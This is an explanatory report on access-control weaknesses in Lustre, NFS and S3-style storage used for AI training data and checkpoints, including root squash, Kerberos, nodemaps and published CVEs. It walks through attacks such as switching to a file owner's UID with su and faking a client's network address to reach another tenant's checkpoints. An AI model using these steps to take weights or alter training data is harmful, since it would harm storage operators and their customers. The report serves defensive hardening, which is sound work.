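# Access control weaknesses in parallel file systems and object stores for AI training data

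## How training clusters store data and how storage decides who may read it

A training cluster is a group of machines, each with several graphics processors (GPUs), that work together on AI models. The machines store little data themselves. Training data and saved models sit on shared storage, a separate set of servers that every machine reaches over a network. Several teams or paying customers often use the same servers at once. Access control is the part of the storage that permits or refuses each request to read or write. Anyone who can copy a saved model has the whole model, and anyone who can alter the training data can alter what a model learns from it.

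Training clusters mostly use two kinds of storage. A parallel file system spreads data over many servers, so that thousands of machines can read and write at once, and presents it as ordinary files and directories. Examples include Lustre, an open-source system developed on scientific supercomputers, and the commercial systems IBM Storage Scale, WEKA and VAST. An object store keeps whole files, called objects, in named containers called buckets, and programs fetch them over HTTP, the web's protocol. Most other object stores copy the interface of Amazon's S3. A training job usually depends on both kinds of storage, which rely on very different evidence of who sent a request.

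### The path of one job's data

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the company Reflection, describes the training of Beam, a language model with about 501 billion parameters whose first training stage ran for 21.9 days on 6,144 GPUs. Before the run, Reflection's engineers converted the training text into the numeric tokens that a model reads and stored them in Google Cloud Storage, an object store. They then copied the tokens to storage inside the cluster, which the training machines reached through NFS (Network File System), a protocol for opening files on a remote server. The loader fetches records by index number, so a job that restarts after a crash can resume at its old position without rereading everything before it.

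The Beam job also wrote to storage, saving a 7.7-terabyte checkpoint, a full copy of the model's weights and training state, every 250 steps. The trainer copies this state from GPU memory into the machine's main memory, and a separate service on the same machine writes it to the file system while training continues. Reflection split the two so that a hanging NFS server would not freeze the trainer, and so that a checkpoint already in memory could still reach storage if the trainer crashed. The split also affects access control, because the write request carries the identity of the service, which may differ from that of the researcher who started the job.

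Other clusters have a similar layout but use different storage systems. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) covers a Korean-run cluster of 63 machines and 504 GPUs that loads data from VAST storage and saves checkpoints to it over NFS, on a network that carries only storage traffic. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) describes the Swiss supercomputer on which the open model Apertus was trained. The model's tokenized data, about 63 terabytes in some 2,800 files, was first stored on a Lustre file system shared with other users. Unrelated jobs slowed the reads so erratically that the team moved the data to solid-state storage and sent the checkpoints to slower hard disks.

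Checkpoints often end up in object stores too. Red Hat's *Configuring model checkpointing for distributed training with Kubeflow Trainer V2* describes saving each checkpoint to the machine's local disk, then uploading it to S3 storage in the background. In *Cosmos 3* (2026), each training process bypasses the file system and writes its own piece of the checkpoint directly to object storage. AWS's *Checkpointing using SMP*, however, requires a shared network file system for one common type of split checkpoint.

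Four parts of this path recur in every case that follows:

- The client is a machine, here usually a training node, that mounts the shared file system, which makes the remote directories appear as if they were local. Its operating-system kernel turns a program's "open this file" into a network request.
- The metadata server holds the file names, the directory tree, each file's owner and permissions, and a map of where the contents lie.
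- The data servers hold the contents, usually cut into stripes so that many of them can serve one large file together.
- The bucket, in an object store, holds objects under names that look like paths, and an administrator can attach rules to it about who may do what.

The metadata server performs most permission checks when a client opens a file, and training jobs open many files. According to *Understanding LLM Checkpoint/Restore I/O Strategies and Patterns* (2025), a single checkpoint can consist of hundreds to thousands of files, and metadata work can make up to 60 percent of file system operations.

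### Authorization by user number

Unix-like systems identify each user by an integer called the UID and each group of users by another called the GID. Each file has an owner, a group and nine permission bits. Microsoft's *File-system authentication and authorization* describes these bits as three sets of read, write and execute permissions, one each for the owner, the group and everyone else.

For example, the checkpoint file `step-5000/shard-0042` belongs to user 20017 and group 3100 and has the permissions `rw-r-----`. The owner may read and write it, group members may read it, and nobody else may do either. When user 20017 opens it from a training node, the following happens.

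1. The program calls the kernel of the node. The kernel knows that the program runs under UID 20017, because the login system or job scheduler started it under that number.
2. The kernel sends the metadata server a request to open the file, together with UID 20017 and the user's group numbers.
3. The metadata server looks up the file. It also checks that the user may pass through each directory above it.
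4. The UID in the request equals the owner's UID, so the owner's bits apply, and they allow reading. The server returns the map of the file's contents.
5. The client fetches the stripes from the data servers.

The same request with UID 20018 and group 3100 would get read access only. With UID 20018 and some other group it would fail.

Nothing in these steps proves that the sender is user 20017. NFS calls this method AUTH_SYS, and Red Hat's *The AUTH_SYS authentication method* rates it less secure because it relies on information that the client provides. An attacker with root, the administrator account with UID 0, can start a program under any UID on that machine. If the attacker chooses 20017, the kernel will send that UID, and the server will receive a request identical to the real user's. Noveck (2026), in *Security for the NFSv4 Protocols*, also considers a fake client, a program that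 sends NFS requests itself and can name any user in them. He thinks checking the sender's network address helps little because attackers can easily defeat the check. His text is a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that standardizes NFS, and the working group has not agreed on much of it, but the weakness he describes follows from the protocol and is not in dispute.

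Root squash is the usual first defence. The server treats any request from UID 0 as if it came from an unprivileged user, so root on a client does not automatically have root access to everyone's files. Noveck explains that if the server grants root unrestricted access, a break-in on one client can compromise the server and, through it, every other client. But the rule applies only to UID 0, so an attacker with root on a client can switch to the UID of a checkpoint's owner and open the file. Root squash therefore protects files that only root can access, but does little for files owned by ordinary users, which include nearly all the datasets and checkpoints on a training cluster.

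### Authorization by signature

Suppose a copy of the same checkpoint shard is in a bucket called `llm-checkpoints`. To read it from the object store, a program uses a pair of keys instead of UID 20017: an access key ID, which works like a user name and is sent with the request, and a secret access key, which is not sent.

The program first assembles a standard description of its request. According to *Authentication*, documentation from the S3-compatible storage company Filebase, this description contains the HTTP method (here GET), the path of the object, the query string, the signed headers and a hash of the body. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the content does. The program hashes the description and joins the result to the time and a few labels to form the "string to sign". It then computes a chain of HMACs, which are codes that depend on both a message and a key, so that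 only someone who has the key can produce or check them.

```
k1          = HMAC("AWS4" + secret key, "20261007")
k2          = HMAC(k1, "us-east-1")
k3          = HMAC(k2, "s3")
signing key = HMAC(k3, "aws4_request")
signature   = HMAC(signing key, string to sign)
```

The first four lines tie the signing key to one date, one region and one service, so an attacker can do less with a leaked signing key than with the secret it came from. The program puts the signature in a header and sends the request. The store looks up the secret that belongs to the access key ID, repeats the calculation and compares the signatures. If someone has changed `shard-0042` to `shard-0043` in transit, the signatures differ and the store rejects the request. AWS also accepts the signed parts of a request only within 15 minutes of their timestamp. It warns that an eavesdropper could still alter any unsigned parts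 during that time.

A valid signature shows only whose key produced the request. The store then checks its policies, the rules for which identities may perform which actions on which objects, to decide whether this identity may read this shard. If no rule allows the read, the store denies it.

Root access on a training node gives an attacker no special privileges in the object store, because root cannot forge a signature without the secret. But the job needs the secret or a substitute for it, so the node must keep it in a file or in the program's memory, or get it from a service that provides it on request. Whoever copies it can usually use it from any machine with a network path to the store, unless a policy restricts where requests may come from.

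Temporary credentials come with a session token and expire after a set time, so a thief can use them for hours rather than the months a permanent key would allow. They can also make a run fail. On Beam, workload identity credentials (short-lived proofs that a cloud system issues to a job in place of a stored key) expired mid-run and crashed it, and the engineers had to add retries to the code that contacts the issuing system.

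### Proving the machine and proving the user

There are ways to put evidence behind a UID without moving to an object store, and they differ in what they prove.

A shared key authenticates the machine. The client and the server hold the same secret, and each proves to the other that it has it through a calculation much like the HMAC above. Lustre has a scheme of this kind, and a 2016 HPCwire article on Lustre security notes that it authenticates nodes, not users. Certificates on an encrypted connection do a similar job. Both block a fake client on a stray laptop, which has no key. Noveck allows that a server can then treat the UIDs from an authenticated machine as "effectively authenticated", but only where an appropriate trust relationship exists. That condition matters because root on a genuine node has the node's key and controls its kernel, so it can send any UID over an authenticated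 connection.

Kerberos proves the user. It works through a central server that both sides trust:

1. The user (or an automated job on the user's behalf) proves an identity to the central server, with a password or a stored key.
2. The central server issues a ticket for the storage service. The ticket names the user and contains a temporary session key, all encrypted so that only the storage service can read it.
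3. The client sends the ticket, plus a message that only a holder of the session key could have made.
4. The storage server decrypts the ticket, takes the user's name from it and looks up the UID itself.

With Kerberos, the UID no longer comes from the client. According to Red Hat's *NFS security with AUTH_GSS*, a malicious client cannot impersonate a user without that user's Kerberos credentials. An attacker with root on a node can still steal the credentials of people whose jobs run there and use them until the tickets expire. Kerberos therefore reduces the blast radius (everything an attacker can reach from one compromised machine) from every user of the file system to those with live tickets on that node. It also adds administrative work. A job that runs unattended for weeks needs somebody or something to renew its tickets, and Malcolm Cowe, then Lustre product manager at Intel, told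 HPCwire that Kerberos was complex to set up and raised political as well as technical problems in large organizations.

Authenticating the machine rather than the user may still be enough to separate tenants (customers, teams or projects that should not reach one another's data). If a node belongs to one tenant, and the server accepts only that tenant's UIDs and directories from the node's key, then someone with root on the node can impersonate other users in the same tenant but not users in other tenants. This separation fails if two tenants share a node, or if a node can obtain the key of another tenant's node.

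### Why supercomputers could rely on the client

Accepting a UID from the client was reasonable on the traditional supercomputers where the practice began, though it looks careless now. One group of administrators installed every node, ordinary users never had root, and a central directory gave each person the same UID on all nodes. The administrators controlled the kernel that filled in the UID as fully as they controlled the storage server, so cryptography between the two would have added work and protected against almost nobody. John Hammond, who worked on Lustre at Intel, described this attitude to HPCwire: "Lustre assumes that if a client could connect, it would connect."

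IETF's *NFSv4 Security Needs* (2020), another draft, follows the same reasoning. It accepted plain AUTH_SYS on a data-centre network that is physically isolated or well firewalled and whose machines run software under sufficient administrative control. It also assumed that all attackers had been excluded. Noveck declines to make a separate allowance for such networks in his 2026 draft. He concedes that AUTH_SYS may be unobjectionable where every node can safely have the same root password, and leaves that judgment to the people who build such networks. He writes that the assumption that everyone inside is trustworthy usually does not hold in an organization of any size.

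Renting out GPU machines breaks the assumption that the people who control the client's kernel also run the storage. A customer who rents a whole machine typically gets root on it, and can then send any UID without having to break into anything.

Containers can break this model less visibly. A container is a packaged program with its own files and libraries that shares the kernel of the machine it runs on, called the host. Researchers expect to bring their own containers, and Coles and colleagues report that the computing centre lets users on Alps supply their whole software stack this way. The danger to storage depends on which UID the container's processes have on the host. If the operator maps the container's root to an unprivileged UID on the host, or forces every container to run under its owner's UID, the old model still holds. Otherwise, a process that is root inside the container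 can switch to UID 20017 without escaping the container, and the host's kernel will pass that UID to any shared file system mounted inside. On Kubernetes, the most common system for running containers across many machines, users can write the UID they want into the job's description unless the administrators forbid it.

Network software can have the same inherited weakness as storage. Friese, Eleliemy and colleagues (2025) found in *Closing the HPC-Cloud Convergence Gap* that the standard software for Slingshot, a supercomputer network, was unsuited to secure use by several tenants because its designers expected one tenant at a time.

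### The attacker: code on one training node

From here on, the attacker is someone with code running on one training node. They may have got it there through a poisoned software package, a tampered container image or a stolen login, or they may be a paying customer of the cluster. They do not initially control the storage servers, the administrators' accounts or the central Kerberos server.

Without root, this code runs under the UID of the job it landed in. It can read and often overwrite whatever that job can, including the job's dataset and checkpoints, and use any object-store key the job can read. It ordinarily cannot change its UID. Sending its own file requests with a made-up UID does not always work either, because Linux's standard NFS server, for example, by default refuses requests from the network ports that ordinary users can open.

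An attacker with root can take any UID on the node, read every key and ticket in its memory, and disable any checks the node itself performs. The attacker can often also change the node's network address, which matters wherever a server uses addresses to tell tenants apart. An attacker without root may be able to get it through a single flaw in the kernel or the container software, and a customer on a rented machine has root from the start.

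## Lustre's default trust in its clients, and what root squash changes

By default, Lustre servers trust whatever user and group IDs (UID and GID) a client sends. They also do not validate clients, and they trust root anywhere on the network, so anyone who becomes root on one client can reach all the data. Degremont (2023), in *Cross-Realm Lustre Kerberos on Large GPU clusters*, described this problem for NVIDIA's SuperPOD, a packaged AI cluster that scales to hundreds of eight-GPU machines and can use Lustre for storage. NVIDIA deployed Kerberos to address it.

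Lustre connections use a security flavor called `null` by default, which provides no authentication, integrity checking or encryption, according to the project's operations manual for its 2.x releases. The Lustre Wiki's *Setting up Lustre Security* warns that without root squash, root on any client can read, modify or delete any file. The manual covers features as late as release 2.15, and neither text limits these statements to older versions.

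Lustre's metadata server enforces permissions, so it needs access to the user and group database, as the clients do (Buisson, 2019, *Lustre & Security*, a talk from the Lustre developer Whamcloud). But the database only lists users and their groups, so the server cannot use it to tell who sent a request.

### What the server does with UID 0

Root squash adds one rule before the permission check. AWS's *Lustre root squash* describes the usual form of this rule, as used in Amazon FSx for Lustre, a cloud service that runs the file system for customers.

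1. The administrator picks a substitute UID and GID, often 65534, which Linux systems commonly reserve for an account called `nobody`. The administrator can also list clients that keep full root privileges. The list identifies each client by its NID, Lustre's network identifier, such as `10.0.1.6@tcp`.
2. A request arrives. If its UID is anything other than 0, the server leaves it alone.
3. If the UID is 0, the server looks for the client's NID on the list of exceptions. If it finds the NID there, the request keeps the powers of root.
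4. Otherwise the server replaces UID 0 with the substitute and then checks permissions in the ordinary way.

Exceptions to root squash exist because creating top-level directories and changing file ownership both require root, but they can easily become too broad. AWS's example of a range, `10.0.[2-10].[1-255]@tcp`, covers 2,295 addresses. Root on any machine with one of those addresses has unrestricted access, and so does an attacker who can take over one of them.

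The checkpoint file from the previous section, `step-5000/shard-0042`, belongs to user 20017 and group 3100 and has the permissions `rw-r-----`. Suppose an attacker has root on a training node that is not on the exception list.

| Request to open the file | UID received | UID used | Permissions applied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker as root, squash off | 0 | 0 | None, root bypasses them | Reads and writes |
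| Attacker as root, squash on | 0 | 65534 | Everyone else, `---` | Refused |
| Root on an excepted client | 0 | 0 | None, root bypasses them | Reads and writes |
| Attacker switched to 20017, squash on | 20017 | 20017 | Owner, `rw-` | Reads and writes |
| The real user 20017 | 20017 | 20017 | Owner, `rw-` | Reads and writes |

Root can switch to 20017 with one command, `su`, and needs no password. A Red Hat guide reposted on Linuxtopia warns that anyone logged in as root on an NFS client can use `su` to reach any files on the share. The same holds for Lustre with the `null` flavor. The Lustre manual describes an equivalent outcome for nodemaps, the rule sets that Lustre applies to groups of clients. When a nodemap's `trusted` property is on and `admin` is off, the server squashes root but gives the clients full use of the file system's real UIDs and GIDs.

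The number 20017 is not hard to find either, because a directory listing shows the owner of each file and the node usually has a list of accounts. An attacker could also try one UID after another and copy the files each one gives access to. On a shared cluster, those would include every ordinary user's datasets and checkpoints.

Root squash is still useful. Many clusters keep shared software in one directory that all nodes use, and if root owns it, a squashed attacker cannot plant code there for other people's jobs to run. But if an ordinary staff account owns it, the attacker can switch to that account as easily as to 20017. Root squash also stops an attacker from creating a root-owned program that runs with root's powers on other nodes, and it limits the damage from accidents, such as a careless deletion command typed as root.

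### Root squash in the managed services

Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle all sell Lustre as a managed service, and none of them enables root squash by default on new file systems. Google is the most open about the feature's limits. Google Cloud's *IP-based access control* calls the access checks "best effort" and states that they are not intended as a security guarantee. It advises customers to prevent users from becoming root and to treat firewall rules as the primary security perimeter, so that only trusted machines running trusted images can reach the file system. It also tells them to disable IP forwarding, because a user could otherwise bypass root squash by impersonating another address.

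The firewall advice is sound, but a firewall controls only which machines can connect. Training nodes must connect to read their data, so an attacker with root on one can send a forged UID through the firewall along with the legitimate traffic.

Turning on root squash can also block legitimate work. By default on Google's service, only root and members of the owning group can write, while the `nobody` account can only read. If a customer squashes every client from the first day, there may be no account that can create a directory, and a training container that runs as root may no longer be able to save checkpoints. The quickest fix in both cases is to exempt the client, which restores its root account's full powers. Google's web console has no setting for root squash, so customers must use the command line or the API.

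Amazon added root squash to FSx for Lustre in May 2022. Until then the service had relied on network controls and ordinary file permissions. AWS's *Amazon FSx for Lustre now supports root squash* (2022) explains that administrators often give users root on their machines so that they can install software or change system settings. It says that with squash on, customers can keep doing this while the file system limits those users to the permissions of a less-privileged account. This is accurate as long as the user's requests carry UID 0, but misleading if the user first switches to a colleague's UID, so Google's warning is the better guide for anyone deciding whether to give users root.

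Microsoft's *Configure root squash settings for Azure Managed Lustre file systems* lists three modes: `None`, the default; `RootOnly`, which works as described above; and the stricter `All`, which replaces the UID of every user on every client outside the trusted list. `All` stops the attack in the table because the server replaces UID 20017 as well. But it also replaces the UID of the real user 20017, so everyone on the untrusted nodes shares one identity and can open whatever that identity owns. The mode therefore suits nodes that serve a single team or only read common data.

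Microsoft's example replaces root with user 1000, the number many Linux distributions give to the first ordinary account on a machine. If a real person at the site has that number, squashing would open that person's files to every attacker with root. An update request also overwrites all existing squash settings, so an administrator who adds one trusted address must repeat the mode and both substitute numbers. Oracle's service offers only `None` and `Root`, with 65534 as the default substitute, according to Oracle's *Updating File System Root Squash Configuration*.

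### Published flaws in Lustre

Lustre's developers intended the behavior described so far. Lustre has also had flaws that let users or machines do things the design forbids, and some of those flaws could be exploited without a root account.

One is CVE-2023-51786 (CVE numbers identify entries in a public catalogue of security flaws), which let users open files and directories that their UID and GID did not permit. According to the Lustre project's announcement, quoted in daniel's (2024) post to the oss-security mailing list, *CVE-2023-51786*, the flaw did not expose anything outside the directory tree visible to the client. If the server confined a tenant to one directory tree, the tenant could not use the flaw to reach another tenant's tree, but colleagues who shared a tree could read each other's files.

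*EXAScaler and Lustre User Namespace Security Exploit* (2024), from the computer maker Eviden, gives part of the cause. Two separate issues combined to trigger the flaw, and disabling user namespaces on the clients blocked it. A user namespace is a Linux feature that gives a process its own set of user numbers, so someone can be root inside a container while remaining an ordinary user outside. Eviden left the details to a bulletin from DDN, which sells EXAScaler, a commercial edition of Lustre. The flaw also affected EXAScaler, the edition that NVIDIA offers with SuperPOD.

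Eviden scored the flaw 8.5 out of 10 and, as of January 2024, knew of no exploitation. *CVE-2023-51786* (2024) from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists a score of 9.1. The sources also differ on the affected versions. MITRE's *CVE-2023-51786* (2024), the official record, lists versions from 2.13 up to the fix in 2.15.4, while the mailing-list post includes clients as old as 2.12 and servers from 2.14.

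The Lustre project handled the disclosure poorly. It released the fix on 23 December 2023 with a release note that mentioned only "a number of useful fixes", and published its security announcement more than nine weeks later, on 27 February 2024. Eviden had published a bulletin on 19 January, but administrators who had read only the release note had little reason to upgrade quickly. The mailing-list post called this a silent fix, and its author could not work out which change had closed the hole.

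Ten years earlier, a different flaw also let one user access another's files. EGI, a federation of European research computing centres, rated it a high risk in its advisory *Vulnerability announced in Lustre* (2014).

A series of flaws published in January 2020 involved malformed messages. A Lustre message contains numbers that describe its contents, such as the length of a field or the count of items in a list, and before release 2.12.3 the server used several of these without checking them. The unchecked number was a count of file locks in Enginsight's *CVE-2019-20426*, a count of the message's buffers in Tenable's *CVE-2019-20429* (2020), and the length of a name sent to the metadata server in GCVE's *CVE-2019-20432* (2020). A record at Intruder describes a similar mistake in the code that runs when a client first connects. A false number made the server read or write outside the memory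 set aside for the message, which crashed its kernel.

The lock, buffer and connection flaws are all rated 7.5 for severity. The ratings are based on an attacker with network access and no account, and on loss of service as the only harm. Under those ratings, an attacker could not use the flaws to steal a checkpoint, but a crashed metadata server would leave running jobs unable to open files or save their state. The developers could fix these flaws by checking the numbers, but they cannot fix the trust in UIDs with a similar check, because with the `null` flavor the message contains nothing to check the UID against.

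### Keeping users away from root

The obvious defence is to deny users root on the clients, as the traditional supercomputer centres did and as Google recommends. According to Buisson, if users of a Lustre site cannot be root, the operator can trust the clients' network addresses and use them to separate tenants. But if users can be root, as may happen in virtual machines or containers, a malicious user may change the client's address, so the site needs Kerberos or shared keys.

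Withholding root from users works well on a managed batch cluster, where the operator installs the nodes and the scheduler starts every job, including containers, under its owner's UID. To act as another user, an attacker would need that person's credentials or a flaw in the system. However, researchers cannot install system packages or change kernel settings themselves, and AWS says these are the tasks for which administrators grant root.

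But the defence has to hold on every machine that mounts the file system, including login nodes, data-transfer servers and any old workstation that somebody forgot to disconnect. CVE-2023-51786 also meant that a site could leak data even if it denied root on every machine. EGI's *HIGH risk vulnerability in Lustre* (2024) warned that the emergency workaround, disabling user namespaces, might not suit nodes whose jobs depend on them to run containers without special privileges. Those sites had to patch quickly or stop running some of their users' containers.

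The reply fails on rented bare-metal machines, because the customer has root access. The provider must enforce limits outside the node, and the simplest way is to give each customer a separate file system that other customers' machines cannot reach. The managed cloud services allow this, since a customer can create a file system on its own network and control which machines connect to it.

The remaining threats are the customer's own staff and any hostile code that gets onto one of their nodes. This adds little risk for a small team whose members may all read every checkpoint, but more for a company that restricts its model weights to a few employees, because anyone else with root on a connected node can get around the restriction.

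Lustre's client-side encryption, available since release 2.14, would partly help such a company. The client encrypts file contents before sending them, and the servers never hold the keys. According to the manual, a user without the key cannot open an encrypted file, so an attacker who switches to UID 20017 on an unrelated node cannot read the file, though they can still delete it. On a node where user 20017 has unlocked the directory, however, only ordinary permissions hide the contents from other users. In a large training job, this applies to every node that reads or writes the encrypted checkpoint.

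## Separating tenants on one Lustre file system

An operator with several customers can build a Lustre file system for each, or put them all on one and have the servers keep them apart. The Lustre Collective's *Practical Multi-Tenancy for HPC/Cloud in 2026*, a talk from the 2026 Lustre User Group, describes three arrangements, in which a tenant is a group of whole machines, a set of containers on machines shared with other tenants, or the only user of its own file system.

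### The three arrangements

In the first arrangement, each machine belongs to one tenant at a time and the servers show it only that tenant's directory tree. This is typical of private clouds and shared supercomputers. The operator can add a tenant or change a tenant's share of the storage space without interrupting the others. Because all tenants use the same servers, one tenant's checkpoint writes can slow another's data loading. The Lustre Collective rates the separation of data as secure only where the network also isolates the tenants' machines from each other.

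The second arrangement is common on recent shared AI clusters. Every machine mounts the same file system, and a container platform such as Kubernetes controls which directory is visible in each container. This is as flexible as the first arrangement and has the same problem with noisy neighbours, but the Lustre servers do nothing to separate tenants.

Large public clouds typically use the third arrangement, in which each tenant has its own file system on its own network. This separates both data and performance. A tenant who crashes a metadata server with a malformed message, as the 2020 flaws allowed, interrupts only their own work. However, the operator needs more infrastructure and automation. Shrinking a tenant's file system is hard, and a tenant who wants more speed usually has to take more capacity too.

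| | Groups of nodes | Containers on shared nodes | One file system per tenant |
|---|---|---|---|
| What tells tenants apart | The client's network address | The container platform | Separate file systems and networks |
| What root on one node can reach | That node's tenant, if addresses are reliable | Potentially every tenant | That node's tenant |
| Separation of performance | Weak | Weak | Strong |
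| Changing a tenant's capacity | Easy | Easy | Hard |

### How a nodemap decides what a client sees

The first arrangement depends on the nodemap, a named set of rules that the servers apply to a range of client addresses. Lustre's developers originally built it mainly to translate user numbers, because two sites sharing a file system might have given the same number to different people. They added most of the isolation features later.

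Suppose that a machine with the NID `10.100.101.17@tcp101` belongs to tenant 1. When it mounts the file system, the following happens.

1. The server reads the client's NID.
2. The server looks for a nodemap whose address range contains that NID. Ranges may not overlap, so at most one can match. If none does, the server applies a fallback called the `default` nodemap.
3. The server presents the nodemap's fileset, here `/tenants/tenant1`, as if it were the top of the file system. The other tenants' directories do not appear anywhere in the tree.
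4. On each later request, the server translates the user and group numbers according to the nodemap. It then checks the translated numbers against the file's owner and permissions.

Nodemaps are invisible to Lustre clients (Buisson, 2024, *Lustre Dynamic Nodemap*). The server alone matches a client to a nodemap, and it does so only once, when the client connects. DDN's *Isolation Explained* therefore advises operators who move a machine to another tenant to update the nodemap and remount the file system on that machine.

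### The numbers in Lustre 2.17

Before Lustre 2.17, an administrator had to list each ID translation separately, for example client UID 530 to stored UID 11000. Buisson (2024), in *Lustre Nodemap Update*, explains that this did not suit cloud providers because millions of entries take up a lot of server memory and a provider may not know which IDs its customers use. Lustre 2.17 lets the server add a fixed offset to every ID from a tenant instead.

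In the example from The Lustre Collective, each tenant gets 100,000 numbers. Three commands do most of the separating for tenant 1:

```
lctl nodemap_add_range   --name tenant1 --range 10.100.101.[0-255]@tcp101
lctl nodemap_add_offset  --name tenant1 --offset 100000 --limit 100000
lctl nodemap_fileset_add --name tenant1 --fileset /tenants/tenant1
```

Tenant 2 has the addresses `10.100.102.[0-255]@tcp102` and an offset of 200,000. The server then stores these numbers:

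| Number the client sends | Stored for tenant 1 | Stored for tenant 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1000, an ordinary user | 101000 | 201000 |
| 99999, the last in range | 199999 | 299999 |
| 0, root | 100000 | 200000 |
| 150000, out of range | No valid number | No valid number |

Both tenants can have a user 1000, and the server treats them as different users. Each tenant's root also maps to an ordinary, nonzero UID on the server. The example enables the `local_admin` role, which lets a mapped root keep root's powers, so a customer can manage file ownership and permissions in their own tree without being UID 0 on the file system. If the administrator leaves the `admin` property off, the server squashes the tenant's root instead.

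The last row shows why the limit matters. If the server just added 100,000 to 150,000, a user of tenant 1 would become 250000, which is tenant 2's user 50000. *Lustre Nodemap Update* (Vef and Buisson, 2025) states that offset ranges cannot overlap and that this guarantees separate numbers for each tenant. Its general rule is that the server squashes any number it does not know, or refuses the request if the `deny_unknown` property is on. Neither talk gives an example with a number above the limit, so an operator should test that case before admitting customers.

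### Checking the example against the manual

The slides list a fileset for each tenant but contain no command that sets it, so an administrator who copied them would leave out the most important restriction. According to Vef and Buisson, the server applies no directory restriction to a nodemap without a fileset, so tenant 1 could mount the whole file system. Only ownership and permissions would then protect tenant 2's files, and tenant 1's root user would still have root's powers.

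The right command depends on the Lustre version. The security chapter of the Lustre manual uses `nodemap_set_fileset` and a second command that makes the setting permanent. The developers have since deprecated the second command in favour of `nodemap_fileset_add`, shown above.

The example has two smaller mistakes. One command limits tenant 1 to 300 gigabytes instead of the planned 300 terabytes. Another, in the middle of tenant 1's settings, switches on `deny_unknown` for tenant 2. Changing the name to tenant 1 may not be enough, because the example relies on squashing to give all of a tenant's files the same project number, which Lustre uses to count storage against a limit. According to the Lustre manual's chapter *Mapping UIDs and GIDs with Nodemap*, `deny_unknown` overrides squashing, so the corrected command might refuse legitimate requests.

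Two talks also set the `trusted` property differently. Buisson (2025), in *Changing nodemap membership paradigms*, sets it to 1, which makes the server skip the list of individual translations. The Lustre Collective sets it to 0 and uses another property, `map_mode`, to apply the list only to project IDs. Neither setup applies the list to user IDs, and Buisson's flow chart places the offset after that step, so UID 1000 becomes 101000 in both.

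The difference concerns project numbers. With `trusted` at 0, the server finds no translation for any project number the tenant sends, so it squashes the number to 0 and adds the offset. Everything tenant 1 writes then counts against project 100000, and the tenant cannot avoid the limit by changing the project numbers on its files. The manual also recommends setting `trusted` to 0 when a client must stay within one project. However, tenants then cannot use their own project numbers.

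On releases without offsets, setting `trusted` to 1 gives much weaker isolation. Ihara, in *Secure Namespace Isolation in Lustre*, describes such a configuration, with `trusted` and `admin` both set to 1. The server then treats user 1000 of one tenant and user 1000 of another as the same user, and each tenant's root is the file system's real root, so only the fileset separates the tenants.

Nodemaps can also lock out legitimate clients. In February 2026 Kurt Strosahl, an administrator at the US physics laboratory Jefferson Lab, reported such a case on the Lustre mailing list. After he activated nodemaps, ordinary clients got "permission denied" when they tried to mount the file system, even though he had marked them as trusted. Hans Henrik (2026) suggested checking the squash numbers, because he thought Lustre's default might differ from the number Red Hat's Linux gives to `nobody`. Strosahl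 also noticed that a test client he had mounted earlier could still write files, so a check on that client alone would have missed the fault.

### What a client with a faked address obtains

All of these rules depend on the client's NID, which the server cannot verify under the default `null` flavor. In his 2024 talk on nodemaps, Buisson says the fileset guarantees isolation as long as the clients' NIDs can be trusted. An attacker with root on a client can change that client's NID.

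An attacker with root on one of tenant 2's machines can pose as a tenant 1 client if the network does not isolate tenants. The attacker picks an unused address in tenant 1's range, such as `10.100.101.50`, reconfigures Lustre's networking and mounts the file system again. The server then applies tenant 1's nodemap, which exposes `/tenants/tenant1` and adds 100,000 to each ID. By switching to UID 1000, the attacker becomes user 101000 and can open that user's checkpoints. As root, the attacker becomes user 100000, which has administrator powers over tenant 1's entire tree and can read, alter or delete any dataset in it.

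This gives no access to tenant 3, but an address in the storage subnet, `10.100.10.[0-255]`, would give far more access. The example puts that whole range into the nodemap for the Lustre servers, with `admin` and `trusted` both on, which the manual describes as full access, as if nodemaps were turned off. Lustre requires both settings for the servers but does not require a range of 256 addresses, so an operator can reduce the risk by listing only the real servers and administrative machines.

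The operator can make the NID reliable by denying tenants root, but must then always know which machines each tenant is using. Kerberos or shared keys, covered in the next section, also make it reliable. If tenants have root and neither Kerberos nor shared keys are available, the network has to enforce the addresses.

Operators usually separate tenants' traffic with VLANs (virtual local networks), and the operator's switch assigns each machine's connection to one. In the 2.17 example, every tenant has a VLAN, and the Lustre servers have a separate address in each. If a machine of tenant 2 uses an address of tenant 1, its traffic still arrives through tenant 2's VLAN, but the server's replies go out through tenant 1's, so the connection should fail. This works only if the operator controls the assignment. If the switch accepts VLAN labels that the customer's machine adds to its own traffic,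 a customer with root access can choose the VLAN as easily as the address.

Uppsala University's computing centre, UPPMAX, needed to separate tenants because its users were root inside their virtual machines and it had no strong authentication. It wanted to isolate up to 200 tenants, at least 50 of them at once. *Multi-tenancy* (Buisson, Favre-Bulle and Mansfield, 2018) describes how DDN built the system on Lustre 2.10. Each tenant got a VLAN, its own Lustre network and one or more virtual routers, which are small virtual machines that pass Lustre traffic between the tenant's network and the servers. Users could not log in to the routers, which blocked traffic from any client with a modified network identifier (NID).

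The routers reduced write bandwidth from 31.1 to 26.7 GiB per second and read bandwidth from 33.8 to 26.3, which was still above the 22.35 that the centre required. They also slowed file creation by about 30 percent. Activating the nodemaps as well made no measurable difference to bandwidth. The slowdown from this kind of isolation therefore comes from making the address reliable, and a site that uses VLANs without routers should avoid most of it.

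None of this protects a tenant's users from one another once an attacker has root on one of the tenant's own machines.

### What is missing, and what Lustre 2.17 adds

The Lustre Collective lists five remaining gaps in Lustre's multi-tenancy:

- Strong authentication of tenants is optional, so a site can run nodemaps without any proof of membership.
- A client, or more exactly a NID, can belong to only one tenant.
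- Tenants' data is not strongly private unless they encrypt it.
- There are no limits on how much bandwidth a tenant may use.
- Tenants cannot use project numbers themselves.

Client-side encryption would also limit the damage from a faked address, because the attacker's machine would not have the tenant's key. In Ihara's example, a security administrator creates an encryption key for each tenant and gives it to the tenant's administrator. Even root on the management machine then cannot read a file in the tenant's directory and gets an error that the required key is not available. However, the security administrator has seen every key, so a customer who wants protection from the operator's staff needs to create its own key.

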